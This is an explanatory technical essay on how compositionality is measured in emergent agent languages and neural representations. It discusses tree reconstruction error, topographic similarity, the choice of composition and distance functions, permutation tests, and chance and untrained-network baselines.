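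When a system has its own representations of the parts, the error can be measured more strictly. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) splits phrases in two according to their grammar, takes a language model's own vectors for the two pieces and for the whole, and fits only the function that combines the pieces. A low error then means that the model's vectors for the pieces, once combined, come close to its vector for the whole. Suppose a model's vector for every two-word phrase is the sum of its word vectors plus a constant vector that marks it as a phrase. A free fit with addition, which chooses the part vectors itself, absorbs the constant into them and reports an error of 0 for the phrases, while the sum of the model's own word vectors misses every phrase by that constant. With the same phrases and the same combining functions, the free fit can never have the larger error,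 because the model's own vectors are among the parts it can choose.

The survey by Peters and colleagues describes TRE as using pre-trained embeddings of the true structure, for example from the word-vector program word2vec. That is closer to this stricter test than to Andreas's definition, in which a search finds the representations of the parts. A reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

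The distance function δ also affects what an error of 0 means. Andreas requires δ to be 0 only when two representations are equal, but his experiments on vectors use cosine distance, which is 0 whenever two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. With cosine distance, an error of 0 shows that the composed vectors have the right direction, but their lengths may be wrong.

### How the two measures are related

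If a code is built from parts, we might expect similar meanings to get similar messages and topographic similarity to be high. Andreas proves a limited version of this. He first needs a distance between derivations, and he uses a tree edit distance, Δ, which counts the primitives that one must change or remove to get from one tree to the other. Write |d| for the number of primitives in d. The definition then has three cases:

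- Two primitives are 0 apart if they are the same and 1 apart if they differ.
- To compare a primitive with a pair ⟨d, d′⟩, match the primitive with one member of the pair and add the size of the other, choosing whichever member gives the smaller total.
- To compare two pairs, either match first member with first and second with second and add the two distances, or match one whole pair with a single member of the other and add the size of the member left out. Again the smallest total counts.

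The paper reverses the first case, giving 1 for identical primitives and 0 for different ones. A blue circle would then be 2 away from itself and 0 away from a red square. The proof uses the correct version. The distance from *circle* to ⟨blue, circle⟩ is 1 because one primitive is left over. For objects with one colour and one shape, Δ is the Hamming distance that topographic similarity normally uses.

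The result, Proposition 1, assumes that no residual is larger than some number ε and that δ meets three conditions:

1. The fitted representations of any two primitives are at most 1 apart.
2. Every fitted primitive is at most 1 away from 0, the element that changes nothing when it is composed with something else.
3. Composition doesn't magnify differences, so δ(θ_i \* θ_j, θ_k \* θ_l) ≤ δ(θ_i, θ_k) + δ(θ_j, θ_l).

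Then for any two inputs x and x′ with derivations d and d′,

δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε.

Two representations can't be much further apart than the derivations behind them.

The first two conditions only set a scale. Dividing all distances by a large enough number always satisfies them, as long as ε shrinks by the same factor. The third holds for addition with any distance that stays the same when both points shift by the same amount. The distance from θ_i + θ_j to θ_k + θ_j is then δ(θ_i, θ_k), and the distance from θ_k + θ_j to θ_k + θ_l is δ(θ_j, θ_l). By the triangle inequality, the distance from θ_i + θ_j to θ_k + θ_l is at most the sum of these two.

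The proof is by induction on tree size. It first shows that the distance from f̂(d) to 0 is at most the number of primitives in d. For a single primitive, this is condition 2. For a pair, since 0 \* 0 = 0, condition 3 implies that the distance from f̂(d) \* f̂(d′) to 0 is at most the sum of the distances from f̂(d) and f̂(d′) to 0. Each of those distances is at most the number of primitives in that member of the pair.

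The next step shows that δ(f̂(d), f̂(d′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) for any two derivations. If both are the same primitive, both sides are 0. If they are different primitives, condition 1 keeps the left side at or below 1. Now suppose the claim holds for all smaller trees. If Δ reaches its minimum by comparing two pairs member by member, condition 3 splits the distance into one part for the first members and one for the second, and the claim already covers both. If Δ reaches its minimum by leaving a member out, we can match that member with 0, because composing with 0 changes nothing. The unmatched member then adds at most its size to the left side, and it adds its size to Δ.

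These steps concern only the imitation, f̂. For the system itself, the distance from f(x) to f(x′) is at most the sum of the distances from f(x) to f̂(d), from f̂(d) to f̂(d′), and from f̂(d′) to f(x′). The first and last of these are residuals of at most ε each, which gives the 2ε.

With the l1 distance halved, so that it counts the letters in which two messages differ, the fits given above for the two small codes satisfy all three conditions of the bound. For Code A, ε is 0, so two messages differ in at most as many letters as their objects differ in attributes. For Code B, the half-and-half fit has an ε of ½, which allows one more letter. A blue circle and a blue square meet this bound exactly, since they differ in one attribute and their messages, ac and bd, differ in two letters. The fit that always predicts *d* has the same average error, but its ε is 1, so the bound is looser. The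 bound depends on the largest residual, so a single very irregular message weakens it for every pair.

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to the cosine distance in Andreas's vector experiments, which can change a lot when both vectors shift by the same amount and is undefined for the zero vector. It also doesn't generally apply to the fit with A and B, which usually has no identity element.

### Why a low error does not guarantee high topographic similarity

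The bound only limits how far apart two representations can be, so representations of very different derivations can be close together or even identical. Andreas illustrates this with arithmetic expressions represented by their results. For example, the four sums 1 + 1, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 2 + 2 are represented by 2, 3, 3 and 4. With addition as the composition function and the numbers 1 and 2 as the parts, the TRE is 0. But 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 have the same representation, while 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 have the representations that are furthest apart, even though the sums in each pair differ in both places. The rank correlation between derivation distance and representation distance over the six pairs of sums is 0.

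One response is to require that a compositional representation also keep different inputs apart. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) includes this requirement, expressiveness, in its definition, and also requires that a simple function produce the representation from symbol sequences with reusable parts. But representations that keep inputs apart can still have low topographic similarity. If *blue* is 1, *red* 11, *circle* 10 and *square* 1, adding them gives 11 for the blue circle, 2 for the blue square, 21 for the red circle and 12 for the red square. All four are distinct and the TRE is 0, but the topographic similarity is again exactly 0, because the change from blue to red nearly cancels the change from circle to square.

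A high topographic similarity doesn't guarantee a low error either. Suppose a sender repeats each letter of Code A and then adds a fifth letter, *e* for a blue circle or a red square and *f* for the other two objects. The messages are aacce, aaddf, bbccf and bbdde. Objects that differ in one attribute have messages three edits apart, and objects that differ in both have messages four edits apart, so the topographic similarity is a perfect 1. But the fifth letter, like the second letter of Code B, encodes an interaction between the two attributes, which no additive fit can reproduce. The TRE is 1, the same as for Code B, whose topographic similarity is −0.5.

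## Choosing which ways of combining parts the fit may use

Code B has a TRE of 1 because the fit had to add its parts. Suppose instead that the fit may use any composition function at all. Represent *blue* as ac, *red* as bd, *circle* as ad and *square* as bc, and define \* by listing four results:

ac \* ad = ac, ac \* bc = bd, bd \* ad = ad, bd \* bc = bc.

Blue with circle now gives ac, blue with square gives bd, red with circle gives ad, and red with square gives bc. These are the four messages of Code B, so the error is 0. The representations of the parts are arbitrary, except that they had to differ from one another. The list that defines \* is a copy of the code and contains everything specific to it.

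### Why an unrestricted function always fits

Andreas states the general result that if every input has its own derivation, some composition function gives a TRE of 0. To prove it, let the imitation f̂ be f itself, and for every input x whose derivation joins those of x_a and x_b, define f(x_a) \* f(x_b) to be f(x). Every residual is then 0. The assumption rules out cases such as two pictures of a blue circle that share a derivation but have different vectors.

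The proof needs one more assumption, that parts with equal representations never produce different wholes, because a function can return only one result for each pair of arguments. Suppose a dataset contains the single words *sofa* and *couch*, with identical vectors, and the phrases *sofa bed* and *couch bed*, with different vectors. All the derivations differ, as the result requires. But zero error on the single words forces the fitted parts for *sofa* and *couch* to be identical, so \* receives the same arguments for both phrases and can't return two different vectors.

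This is rarely a problem in practice. Trained vectors are almost never exactly equal, and in the colour-and-shape game no primitive occurs alone, so the search can give every primitive a different vector. Any code for coloured shapes therefore has a TRE of 0 under some composition function.

### The same dispute in the philosophy of language

Philosophers and linguists had already argued about whether compositionality excludes anything. In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that one can turn any assignment of meanings to expressions into a compositional one. Let m(s) be the original meaning of an expression s, and write s.t for s followed by t. His theorem gives each expression a new meaning μ(s), which is a function, such that

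μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The first equation makes the new meanings compositional, and the second lets us recover the old ones. Each function μ(s) is a list of inputs and outputs. It returns m(s) for the input s and, for each t that can follow s, it returns μ(s.t) for the input μ(t). Because an expression might combine with itself, μ(s) may have to accept itself as an argument. Zadrozny therefore uses a version of set theory in which sets can contain themselves.

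His example is the idiom *high seas*, which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. The new meaning of *high* is a function with one entry for *wall*, which gives a high wall, and another for *seas*, which gives the open sea. This is mathematically valid, since a function can be defined case by case.

Andreas's proof puts the table into the composition function. Zadrozny keeps the operation fixed, always applying one function to another, and puts the table into the parts. Restricting the operation is therefore not enough if the parts can be any kind of object. Tree reconstruction prevents this when the operation is addition, because each fitted part has the same dimensions as the system's own representations. *Blue* gets a single vector, which has no room for a separate entry for every shape.

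Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, replied that such theorems are of no use to semanticists. He shows that an assignment of meanings is compositional exactly when replacing a part with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. An assignment with no synonyms is therefore always compositional. A much simpler way than Zadrozny's to remove all synonyms is to make the new meaning of each expression a pair of the expression and its old meaning. Westerståhl objects that Zadrozny's construction also makes every meaning unique, without giving any reason to think that the expressions differ in meaning.

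Kazmi and Pelletier raised two other objections in a 1998 paper. In *Semantic Compositionality*, Pelletier summarises one as the claim that the new meanings are at most "pointers to meanings". In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Lappin and Zadrozny report the other, that one could just as well let every expression mean itself, which is compositional and still allows the original meaning to be looked up.

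Lappin and Zadrozny answer that the construction can respect synonyms. In a version that adds an end marker to each expression, two expressions that are interchangeable everywhere receive the same new meaning. If two expressions have the same old meaning but are not interchangeable, every compositional assignment must give them different meanings. Critics who want them to share a meaning are adding a requirement that isn't in the definition of compositionality.

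The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about when a theorist may give the parts new meanings. Sometimes doing so is reasonable. Zadrozny compares two grammars for numerals. One builds 327 by attaching 7 to 32, and its rule is 10 × 32 + 7. The other attaches 3 to 27, which needs 3 × 100 + 27, and the multiplier depends on how many digits follow the 3. He proves that no polynomial in the two values works for the second grammar. In fact no function of the two values does, because 7 and 07 have the same value, but attaching 3 to them gives 37 and 307. If the meaning of a numeral includes its length as well as its value, a short rule works.

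In tree reconstruction, the person measuring has to restrict how the fitted parts may combine, because nobody has an independent judgement about what a sender's vector for *blue* ought to be. With an English word like *high*, speakers' opinions about what it means can count against a strange new meaning.

Zadrozny's own remedy is to require the function to belong to a chosen class, and he calls a semantics that meets this requirement systematic. The class must be fairly small. Pelletier mentions a proposal that the function be computable, but Zadrozny shows that his construction is computable whenever the original meanings are, and for a finite code a lookup table can always compute the function. Polynomials of unlimited degree also exclude nothing when the data are finite, because some polynomial fits any given set of values. Polynomials of degree 1 do exclude some data. In two variables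 they have three coefficients, so three suitable values determine the function and every further value tests it.

### Addition, matrices and a small network

Korbak and colleagues tried three composition functions on the codes they had built by hand:

- addition, θ + θ′;
- a linear function, Aθ + Bθ′, with fitted matrices A and B;
- a network with 50 hidden units, W₂ tanh(W₁₁θ + W₁₂θ′ + b₁) + b₂, in which the search fits all the matrices and both constant vectors.

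Addition and the linear function gave similar scores. The network had a low error even on the random and holistic codes, which have no parts to find, and Korbak and colleagues attributed this to severe overfitting. The network's parameter count supports their explanation. A holistic code for 625 objects with two-symbol messages needs at least 25 distinct symbols, so its vectors have at least 50 entries. The network then has at least 7,600 parameters, while the 625 messages contain only 1,250 symbols in total.

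The size of a composition function isn't a reliable guide to its flexibility, though. With 50-entry vectors, A and B contain 5,000 adjustable numbers between them, and in this game they add nothing to what addition can do. The prediction for colour i and shape j is

A c_i + B s_j.

If we set c′_i = A c_i and s′_j = B s_j, the linear prediction becomes c′_i + s′_j, an additive fit with the same error. Conversely, the linear function becomes addition when A and B both leave vectors unchanged, so the lowest possible error is the same for the linear and additive functions. Any difference in measured scores comes from the search for the best fit, or from the small penalty on large numbers that Korbak and colleagues include in the fit.

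The matrices can make a difference only when the same primitive occurs in more than one place. In a scene with two objects, each having a colour and a shape, the fit predicts

A(A c₁ + B s₁) + B(A c₂ + B s₂) = AA c₁ + AB s₁ + BA c₂ + BB s₂.

*Green* can describe either object, so its one vector has to work with both AA and BA. If *green* could describe only the first object, its vector could absorb AA as before.

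The same thing happens when both members of a single pair come from one list. Suppose a message names two shapes in order, so that a circle followed by a square is cs and a square followed by a circle is sc. Addition predicts the same message for both. With the l1 distance, the average error over these two messages is at least 2, equivalent to one wrong letter per message. With matrices the error is 0, because A can keep a letter in first position while B moves it to second. A primitive that also occurs alone, like the single words in Andreas's phrase experiment, creates a similar conflict, because its vector must both match the word itself and help build the phrase.

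Addition can fit a code in which the order of letters matters. In one of Korbak and colleagues' codes, the letter *d* means *blue* in first position and *square* in second position. They class this code as needing a composition function that is sensitive to order, but addition fits it exactly, because *blue* can be a *d* in first position and *square* a *d* in second position. Addition fails when a part can fill either slot.

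The matrices can at most give each primitive a separate vector for each place it occupies. They cannot make the contribution of *blue* depend on whether the object is a circle or a square, so the TRE of Code B stays at 1 for any matrices A and B.

The network can represent such interactions, but it also gave a poor score to a code that has structure, Korbak and colleagues' context-sensitive code, in which message length depends on which attributes the receiver needs. The linear function gave that code a good score. A network with enough hidden units can closely imitate a linear function, so its minimum error shouldn't be much higher. Either 50 units were too few, or the search stopped at a poor solution.

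### The distance function changes what addition can fit

Korbak and colleagues measure the error on messages with cross-entropy, and Andreas measures it with the l1 distance. This choice can change the same code's score from the worst to the best.

Neither paper works through this example, but it follows from their definitions. Each colour and each shape has a number, and an object's symbol stands for the difference s = d₁ − d₂, where d₁ is the colour's number and d₂ is the shape's. With two colours and two shapes, numbered 0 and 1, the symbols for the four objects are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Under the l1 distance, the best additive fit has an average error of 1, by the same reasoning as for the second letter of Code B. A fit that always predicts the symbol 0 has the same average error, so using the colour and shape does not reduce the error.

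Cross-entropy requires something weaker. The fit adds up a score for each possible symbol, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, with the highest score getting the highest probability. The scores don't have to equal 0 or 1. They only have to put the right symbol on top, and these scores do:

score of symbol s = 2s·d₁ − 2s·d₂ − s².

The formula comes from expanding −(s − (d₁ − d₂))², which is largest when s equals d₁ − d₂. The term −(d₁ − d₂)² in the expansion is the same for every symbol s, so softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are the sum of 2s·d₁ − s², which goes in the colour's vector, and −2s·d₂, which goes in the shape's.

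| Colour, shape | Symbol sent | Score of −1 | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The correct symbol has the highest score in every row. Multiplying all the vectors by 10 gives it a probability above 0.9999 each time, and larger multiples bring the penalty as close to 0 as we like. The formula works for any number of colours and shapes. Addition followed by softmax is a nonlinear composition function, even though papers report it as addition.

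The result reverses if the difference wraps around, as the hours do on a clock. Let there be n colours, n shapes and n symbols, with s = (d₁ − d₂) mod n. An additive fit gives symbol s the score a(d₁, s) + b(d₂, s). The cross-entropy for one object is

log Σ_t exp(score of t) − (score of the symbol sent),

where t runs over all n symbols.

When every a and b is 0, each symbol has probability 1/n. The slope of the total loss with respect to a(d₁, s) is the probability given to s, summed over all n shapes, minus the number of times colour d₁ comes with symbol s. The sum is n × 1/n = 1. The count is also 1, because with a full wrap each colour produces every symbol exactly once. The slope is therefore 0, and the same argument gives a slope of 0 for every b. The loss is convex in a and b, so this point is a global minimum.

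Therefore, no additive fit can beat uniform guessing, which has a loss of log n per symbol, or about 3.22 for n = 25 with natural logarithms. The same is true of sums that wrap around. The linear function does no better, since A and B can be absorbed into the vectors of the parts. The second letter of Code B is the case n = 2.

So it matters whether Korbak and colleagues' entangled code wraps. Their formulas take sums and differences modulo 10. Their printed example has only five colours and five shapes, so the differences run from −4 to 4 and the sums from 0 to 8, and no two differences or two sums share a letter. The scores they report come from 25 colours and 25 shapes, and the paper doesn't say what modulus that run used. The entangled code most likely did not wrap fully, because they report a good score for it, and a full wrap modulo 25 would have left the linear fit at the level of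 guessing. Their released source code would settle the question.

A code that wraps around is hardly less regular than one that doesn't. For example, the symbol could be where a dial with n positions stops after the colour turns it forwards d₁ steps and the shape turns it back d₂ steps. The only parameters to fit are the numbers of steps for each part, and the rule reproduces the code perfectly. An additive fit scores the same code as if it had no compositional structure, because it cannot express this rule.

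### Fixing the class, or charging for it

Andreas concludes that researchers must commit to a restricted composition function before measuring. If they try several functions and report the one with the lowest error, they have in effect used a larger class than they report. The same problem arises if they choose between l1 and cross-entropy after seeing the scores.

A researcher who doesn't know which class is appropriate can report the error for several, in this order: a constant that ignores the input, addition, the linear function and a small network, all fitted with the same distance function. In the colour-and-shape game, a drop in error from the constant to addition measures what colour and shape contribute separately. A drop from addition to the linear function would point to a faulty search, since their true minima are equal. A drop from the linear function to the network could come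 from a real interaction between the attributes or only from the network's capacity, and Korbak and colleagues' holistic code shows how large the effect of capacity can be. Fits to scrambled versions of the code help to tell these two explanations apart. If the error rises substantially from one class to the next, the search has probably failed.

A different approach allows any composition function but charges for its complexity. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Let Z be the representations and W a set of symbol sequences that describe them. The compositionality of Z is

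C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), with K(Z|W) = K(f) + K(Z|W, f).

Here f is the function that turns symbol sequences into representations, the opposite direction from the sender's f. K(f) is the length of this rule, and K(Z|W, f) is the number of extra bits needed to correct its errors. Tree reconstruction error (TRE) corresponds roughly to the correction term alone. An unrestricted composition function reduces that term to 0 by moving all of the description length into K(f), which TRE doesn't measure.

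For 25 colours and 25 shapes, a table of all 625 two-symbol messages takes about 5,800 bits, since each symbol from an alphabet of 25 takes about 4.6 bits. A code with one symbol per colour and one per shape needs only 50 entries, or about 230 bits, plus a short instruction to join them. For sequences of M symbols from a vocabulary of V, a full table has V^M entries, while a list of parts grows only in proportion to V. Rules in which neighbouring words interact fall in between, so partly regular codes get intermediate scores.

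In the general definition, the search for the shortest program also finds W, which removes the need for a derivation but makes the search enormous. A second version takes W as given, and the paper estimates this version on trained agents using prequential coding. For each message in turn, a network trained on the earlier message-object pairs predicts the object behind it. The worse the prediction, the more bits are needed to encode the object, and the total number of bits estimates K(Z|W).

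Agents trained in the ordinary way had a code that scored 1, the lowest possible score, which means that the mapping from messages to objects is arbitrary. Agents whose networks were periodically reset and then taught by the previous generation scored higher. Topographic similarity ranked the two groups in the same order, but it has no value that marks a code as arbitrary in this sense.

The paper also applied the measure to English image captions and their machine translations into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, using vectors from a multilingual model to represent the meanings. All five languages scored about the same, with Japanese slightly higher. Topographic similarity was near 0 for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese. The paper did not estimate K(Z) for these languages, so the similar scores depend partly on the assumption that the languages are equally expressive.

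No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, and the paper does not try to estimate C(Z) for any learned representation without a given W. Any practical estimate also depends on a choice similar to the choice of class. Subtraction modulo 25 takes a single line of code, so its true complexity would be small and the wrapped code would count as highly regular. With prequential coding, the estimated complexity depends on how many examples the network needs before it predicts such differences correctly, which varies with its architecture and training. The paper acknowledges that more tightly constrained measures, such as a linear rule, may be more stable because they leave fewer modelling choices open.

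## Checking a score against chance and against trivial codes

Even a code that assigns messages arbitrarily gets some score. To find the score that chance alone produces, we can shuffle the system's messages among the meanings and compute the score again. Repeating this about a thousand times gives a range of chance scores to compare with the real one. The shuffled codes contain the same messages as the real code, so they match it in length, vocabulary and number of distinct messages.

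### Shuffling four messages

With four meanings we can list every shuffle. Code A joins a letter for the colour to a letter for the shape, and its messages ac, ad, bc and bd can go to the four objects in 24 ways. The pairs ac–bd and ad–bc differ in both letters, and all other pairs differ in one. In 8 of the 24 assignments, the messages that differ in both letters go to objects that differ in both colour and shape, and the topographic similarity is 1. The other 16 score −0.5, like Code B, so the mean is (8 − 8)/24 = 0.

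A random assignment therefore gets a perfect score with probability 8/24, so the p-value of a perfect score is 1/3. With addition as the composition function, TRE is 0 for the same 8 assignments and 1 for the other 16, so it gives the same p-value. No code for two colours and two shapes can pass the usual 5% threshold. This problem soon disappears with larger sets of objects. With two colours and three shapes, 12 of the 720 assignments have a perfect topographic similarity, or 1 in 60. With three of each, 72 of 362,880 do, or 1 in 5,040.

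The p-value has to count shuffles that equal the observed score as well as those that exceed it, which matters in small cases. *Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data*, a review, defines the p-value as the share of shuffled correlations greater than the observed one. Under that rule Code A would have a p-value of 0, since no correlation exceeds 1.

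Some researchers report the result of the shuffle as the score itself. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two instances of the language model Llama 3 70B learn and use invented words for groups of one to three shapes in three colours. Their "TopSim" is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real correlation and the mean of the shuffled ones. The highest value was 7.13, for a language that used *ginupepi* for two copies of one shape whatever their colour. The perfect Code A has a z-score of 1.41, because the chance scores for four objects have a standard deviation of 0.71. A z-score depends on the number of objects as well as the strength of the pattern, so it can't be compared with a correlation.

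### Why the ordinary p-value misleads

Statistical software usually prints a p-value beside a rank correlation, calculated as if every pair of objects were a separate observation. But the pairs share objects, and changing one message changes its distance to all the others.

In the four-meaning case, two of the six message distances are 2 and the rest are 1. If the pairs were independent, the two large distances could fall on any two of the six pairs, giving 15 arrangements. One matches the meanings, so the p-value would be 1/15. But only three of the 15 arrangements are possible, because each message is two letters away from exactly one other message. The correct p-value is therefore 1/3.

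The error can be larger with many objects. Lazaridou and colleagues trained their agents on 363 concepts, which form 65,703 pairs. If the pairs were independent, chance scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.004. The true value could be as high as about 0.05, because one unusual concept that gets an unusual message by chance affects 362 pairs at once. But in a complete grid of colours and shapes, every object has the same average distance from the others, and the ordinary formula for the spread is nearly right when there are many objects.

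Shuffling whole messages, rather than single distances, preserves the dependence between distances that share a message. This procedure is the Mantel test, introduced in a 1967 paper on detecting clusters of cancer cases in space and time.

### What a significant shuffle test leaves open

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated quantities that each vary smoothly across a map. A Mantel test at the 5% level should report a link in 5% of such cases, but with the smoothest quantities it reported one in 25% to 40% of cases at 50 sites and in up to 55% at 200 sites. Shuffling breaks any link between the two quantities, but it also destroys the smoothness of one of them. The shuffled correlations then vary too little, so a correlation that arose by chance can look significant.

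Other statisticians had found the test valid in their own simulations. Guillot and Rousset reply that those simulations had no smoothness, or smoothness at a scale too small to matter. Both sides' results fit Guillot and Rousset's condition that the test works if at least one of the quantities has no such structure. The size of the problem varies with the data. When *Unpacking lithic assemblage variability in the Early Upper Palaeolithic*, a 2026 study of stone tools, corrected for spatial structure, a p-value below 0.001 rose to 0.005 or 0.017, depending on a setting, but the correlation remained significant.

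For an emergent code, the shuffle test is an exact test of the hypothesis that messages were assigned to inputs at random. But even untrained networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so rejecting that hypothesis is weak evidence that training produced the structure.

A statistically significant score can also be tiny. Lazaridou and colleagues report a score of 0.006 for one of their image games, in a column of results marked p < 0.01. Their 3,000 training images form about 4.5 million pairs, enough to make a very weak pattern detectable.

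A different permutation test compares training methods. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) shuffled method labels across runs, with ten random seeds per method. Some changes to training raised topographic similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03, but these gains were statistically significant. This test shows that one method reliably scores higher than another, but both might still score close to an untrained network.

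### How much an additive fit explains by chance

An additive fit can explain part of any code. Suppose there are a colours and b shapes, every combination occurs once, and we measure squared error. The explained variance is the fraction by which the additive fit reduces this error compared with the best constant vector.

If we shuffle the messages, the expected explained variance is

(a + b − 2) / (ab − 1).

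The formula follows from counting directions. After we subtract the average message, the ab messages can vary in ab − 1 independent directions, of which colour accounts for a − 1 and shape for b − 1. Shuffling spreads the variance evenly over all the directions on average, so colour and shape together explain a share proportional to their number of directions. The values below come from this calculation, not from a published experiment.

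| Colours × shapes | Messages | Variance explained by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 33% |
| 25 × 25 | 625 | 7.7% |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 2.0% |

The 24 assignments confirm the top row. The additive fit explains all the variance in 8 of them and half in the other 16, an average of 67%. With three attributes of two values each, as in the eight-object game of Talebirad and colleagues, the expected share of variance explained is 3/7, or 43%.

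The formula doesn't include message length or vocabulary size, so the chance level is the same for any set of messages. The formula requires squared error and one message per combination. For the l1 distance or cross-entropy, the researcher has to shuffle the messages and refit several times to estimate the chance level.

### Scoring the fit on combinations it has not seen

The researcher can also fit the parts on some combinations and measure the error on the rest. In Code A, for example, the fourth message can be predicted from the other three. If each message is the sum of its parts, the message for a blue circle must equal the message for a blue square plus the message for a red circle minus the message for a red square, or ad + bc − bd. The first position gives a + b − b = a and the second gives d + c − d = c, so the prediction is ac, which is correct.

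For Code B the same sum is bd + ad − bc. The first position correctly gives *a*, but the second gives two *d*s minus a *c*, when the true letter is *c*. The l1 error is 4, as much as two wrong letters, although only one position is wrong. The three fitted messages have an error of 0, because an additive fit can reproduce any three messages in this grid, but held-out scoring clearly separates the two codes.

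Averaged over all 24 assignments, the additive prediction for a held-out message has a squared error of 5.33, compared with 1.78 for the mean of the other three messages. Predicting held-out messages from the parts of an arbitrary code is therefore worse on average than ignoring the parts, so positive explained variance is evidence of real regularity. Held-out scoring also exposes a composition function that has memorised the code, since a memorised table has no entry for a new combination.

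Every colour and shape must occur in the fitted combinations, and those combinations must link them all into one connected set. If each colour appears with only one shape, the fit can divide each message between the colour and the shape in any way, so the prediction for a new combination is undetermined.

To test a fit, a researcher can withhold messages for objects that the agents know well. This differs from testing the agents on new objects. Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents on 90% of the objects and tested them on the other 10%, whose attribute values had never occurred together in training. They computed the compositionality scores on the training objects.

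### Constant and nearly constant codes

Suppose a sender writes jjjj for every object. Assigning jjjj to every colour and nothing to every shape reproduces the code, so the TRE is 0. Topographic similarity is undefined, and so is the explained variance, because the constant vector already fits the code with no error.

Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents and found that pairs whose codes had a lower TRE tended to earn less reward, with a correlation of 0.57 between TRE and reward. He attributes this largely to trivial strategies, such as sending the same message whatever the sender sees. Trivial strategies may not be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still 0.38 among the pairs that earned a reward above 0.5 on new objects.

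A nearly constant code can also get a misleadingly good TRE. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, a sender might write aa for 624 objects and bb for the remaining one. The best additive fit under the l1 distance predicts aa every time, so the total error is 4 and the TRE is 4/625 = 0.0064. Yet the fitted parts explain no more than a constant vector would, and only one message in 625 identifies its object. The topographic similarity is exactly 0, because every object, including the one labelled bb, is 1 away from the same number of objects and 2 away from the rest.

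Less extreme codes can also lose distinctions without a drop in their structure scores. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues passed their languages through eight generations of model learners, the share of distinct signals fell from 71% to 52%, while topographic similarity rose slightly, though not significantly. They also measured how many of the letter sequences in the signals were unique, and this fell significantly. They treat a low value as a hint of reusable parts when topographic similarity also rises, but repeating whole signals lowers the value too.

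### Untrained networks

A network's architecture can make its representations compositional before training starts. In the game of Chaabouni and colleagues, the sender receives each object as a list of one-hot vectors, one per attribute, joined end to end. A linear layer turns this list into the sender's first internal state, a vector of 500 numbers. For colour i and shape j, that state is

f(x) = u_i + v_j + c,

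where u_i and v_j are the columns of the weight matrix for that colour and shape, and c is a constant vector. This is an additive composition. If we take u_i + c as the colour's part and v_j as the shape's part, the TRE is exactly 0 for any weights at all, including the random ones the network starts with. It stays at 0 throughout training and would do so even if the agents never learned to communicate. A TRE of 0 for this state is therefore a property of the input format and the layer. Chaabouni and colleagues measured the messages, which come out of a nonlinear recurrent network, and the argument does not apply to those.

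Topographic similarity also starts high for such a state. With 25 colours, 25 shapes and 500 random weights per attribute value, two objects that share an attribute are almost always closer together than two that share none. The Spearman correlation between Hamming distance and Euclidean distance is about 0.46, close to the ceiling for untied distances on this grid. So a score of 0.46 in a trained network could mean that nothing has changed.

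Lazaridou and colleagues saw a similar effect in messages. Their randomly initialised, untrained agents performed at chance in the game, but similar objects still received somewhat similar messages. They suggest that structured input may be enough to produce structured messages. They plotted the relationship between object similarity and message similarity for the untrained agents but didn't report their topographic similarity, so it's unclear how much of the trained agents' score of 0.26 was present before training.

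When Andreas followed an image classifier through training, TRE was low at first, rose, and then fell again. He attributes the low start to early representations being nearly constant, so that they hardly distinguish between inputs. A low TRE at the end of training is more informative if the representations also carry information about the input.

The appropriate control is to score several untrained copies of the same architecture, with different random weights, on the same objects. The difference between the trained and untrained scores is what training added. For the sender's first state above, the trained and untrained TRE scores cannot differ.

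### Dividing by the error for random attributes

The TRE ratio in *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* builds a chance level into the score by comparing the real attributes with a random matrix of zeros and ones. A ratio near 1 means that the real attributes describe the representations no better than random ones. Some representations are easy to decompose whatever the attributes. The paper's example comes from variational autoencoders, networks whose training pushes their representations towards a bell-shaped distribution.

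However, a random matrix also lacks the statistical structure of real attributes, which vary in frequency and tend to be correlated, as wing colour and back colour are in birds. Overlapping attributes give the fit less freedom than independent random columns, so random attributes may have an advantage. Shuffling the real attribute lists among the objects preserves the frequencies and the overlaps. For the two small codes, this shuffle gives an average TRE of 2/3, so Code A has a ratio of 0 and Code B a ratio of 1.5. Like explained variance, the ratio is undefined for a constant code.

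### Spare channel capacity

A sender's channel capacity is the number of messages available to it, which equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that a good measure of compositionality should depend little on capacity, but in their experiments topographic similarity fell clearly as capacity rose. So did bag-of-symbols disentanglement, which measures the extent to which each symbol's count carries information about only one attribute.

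Synonyms may be part of the reason. Suppose a sender with spare letters writes *blue* as *a* for circles and *e* for squares, and *red* as *b* for circles and *f* for squares. The messages are ac, ed, bc and fd. The first letter still identifies the colour and the second the shape, but the topographic similarity is 0.5 and the additive TRE is 1. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) makes the same point about synonyms and free word order, and for that reason reports several other measures alongside topographic similarity.

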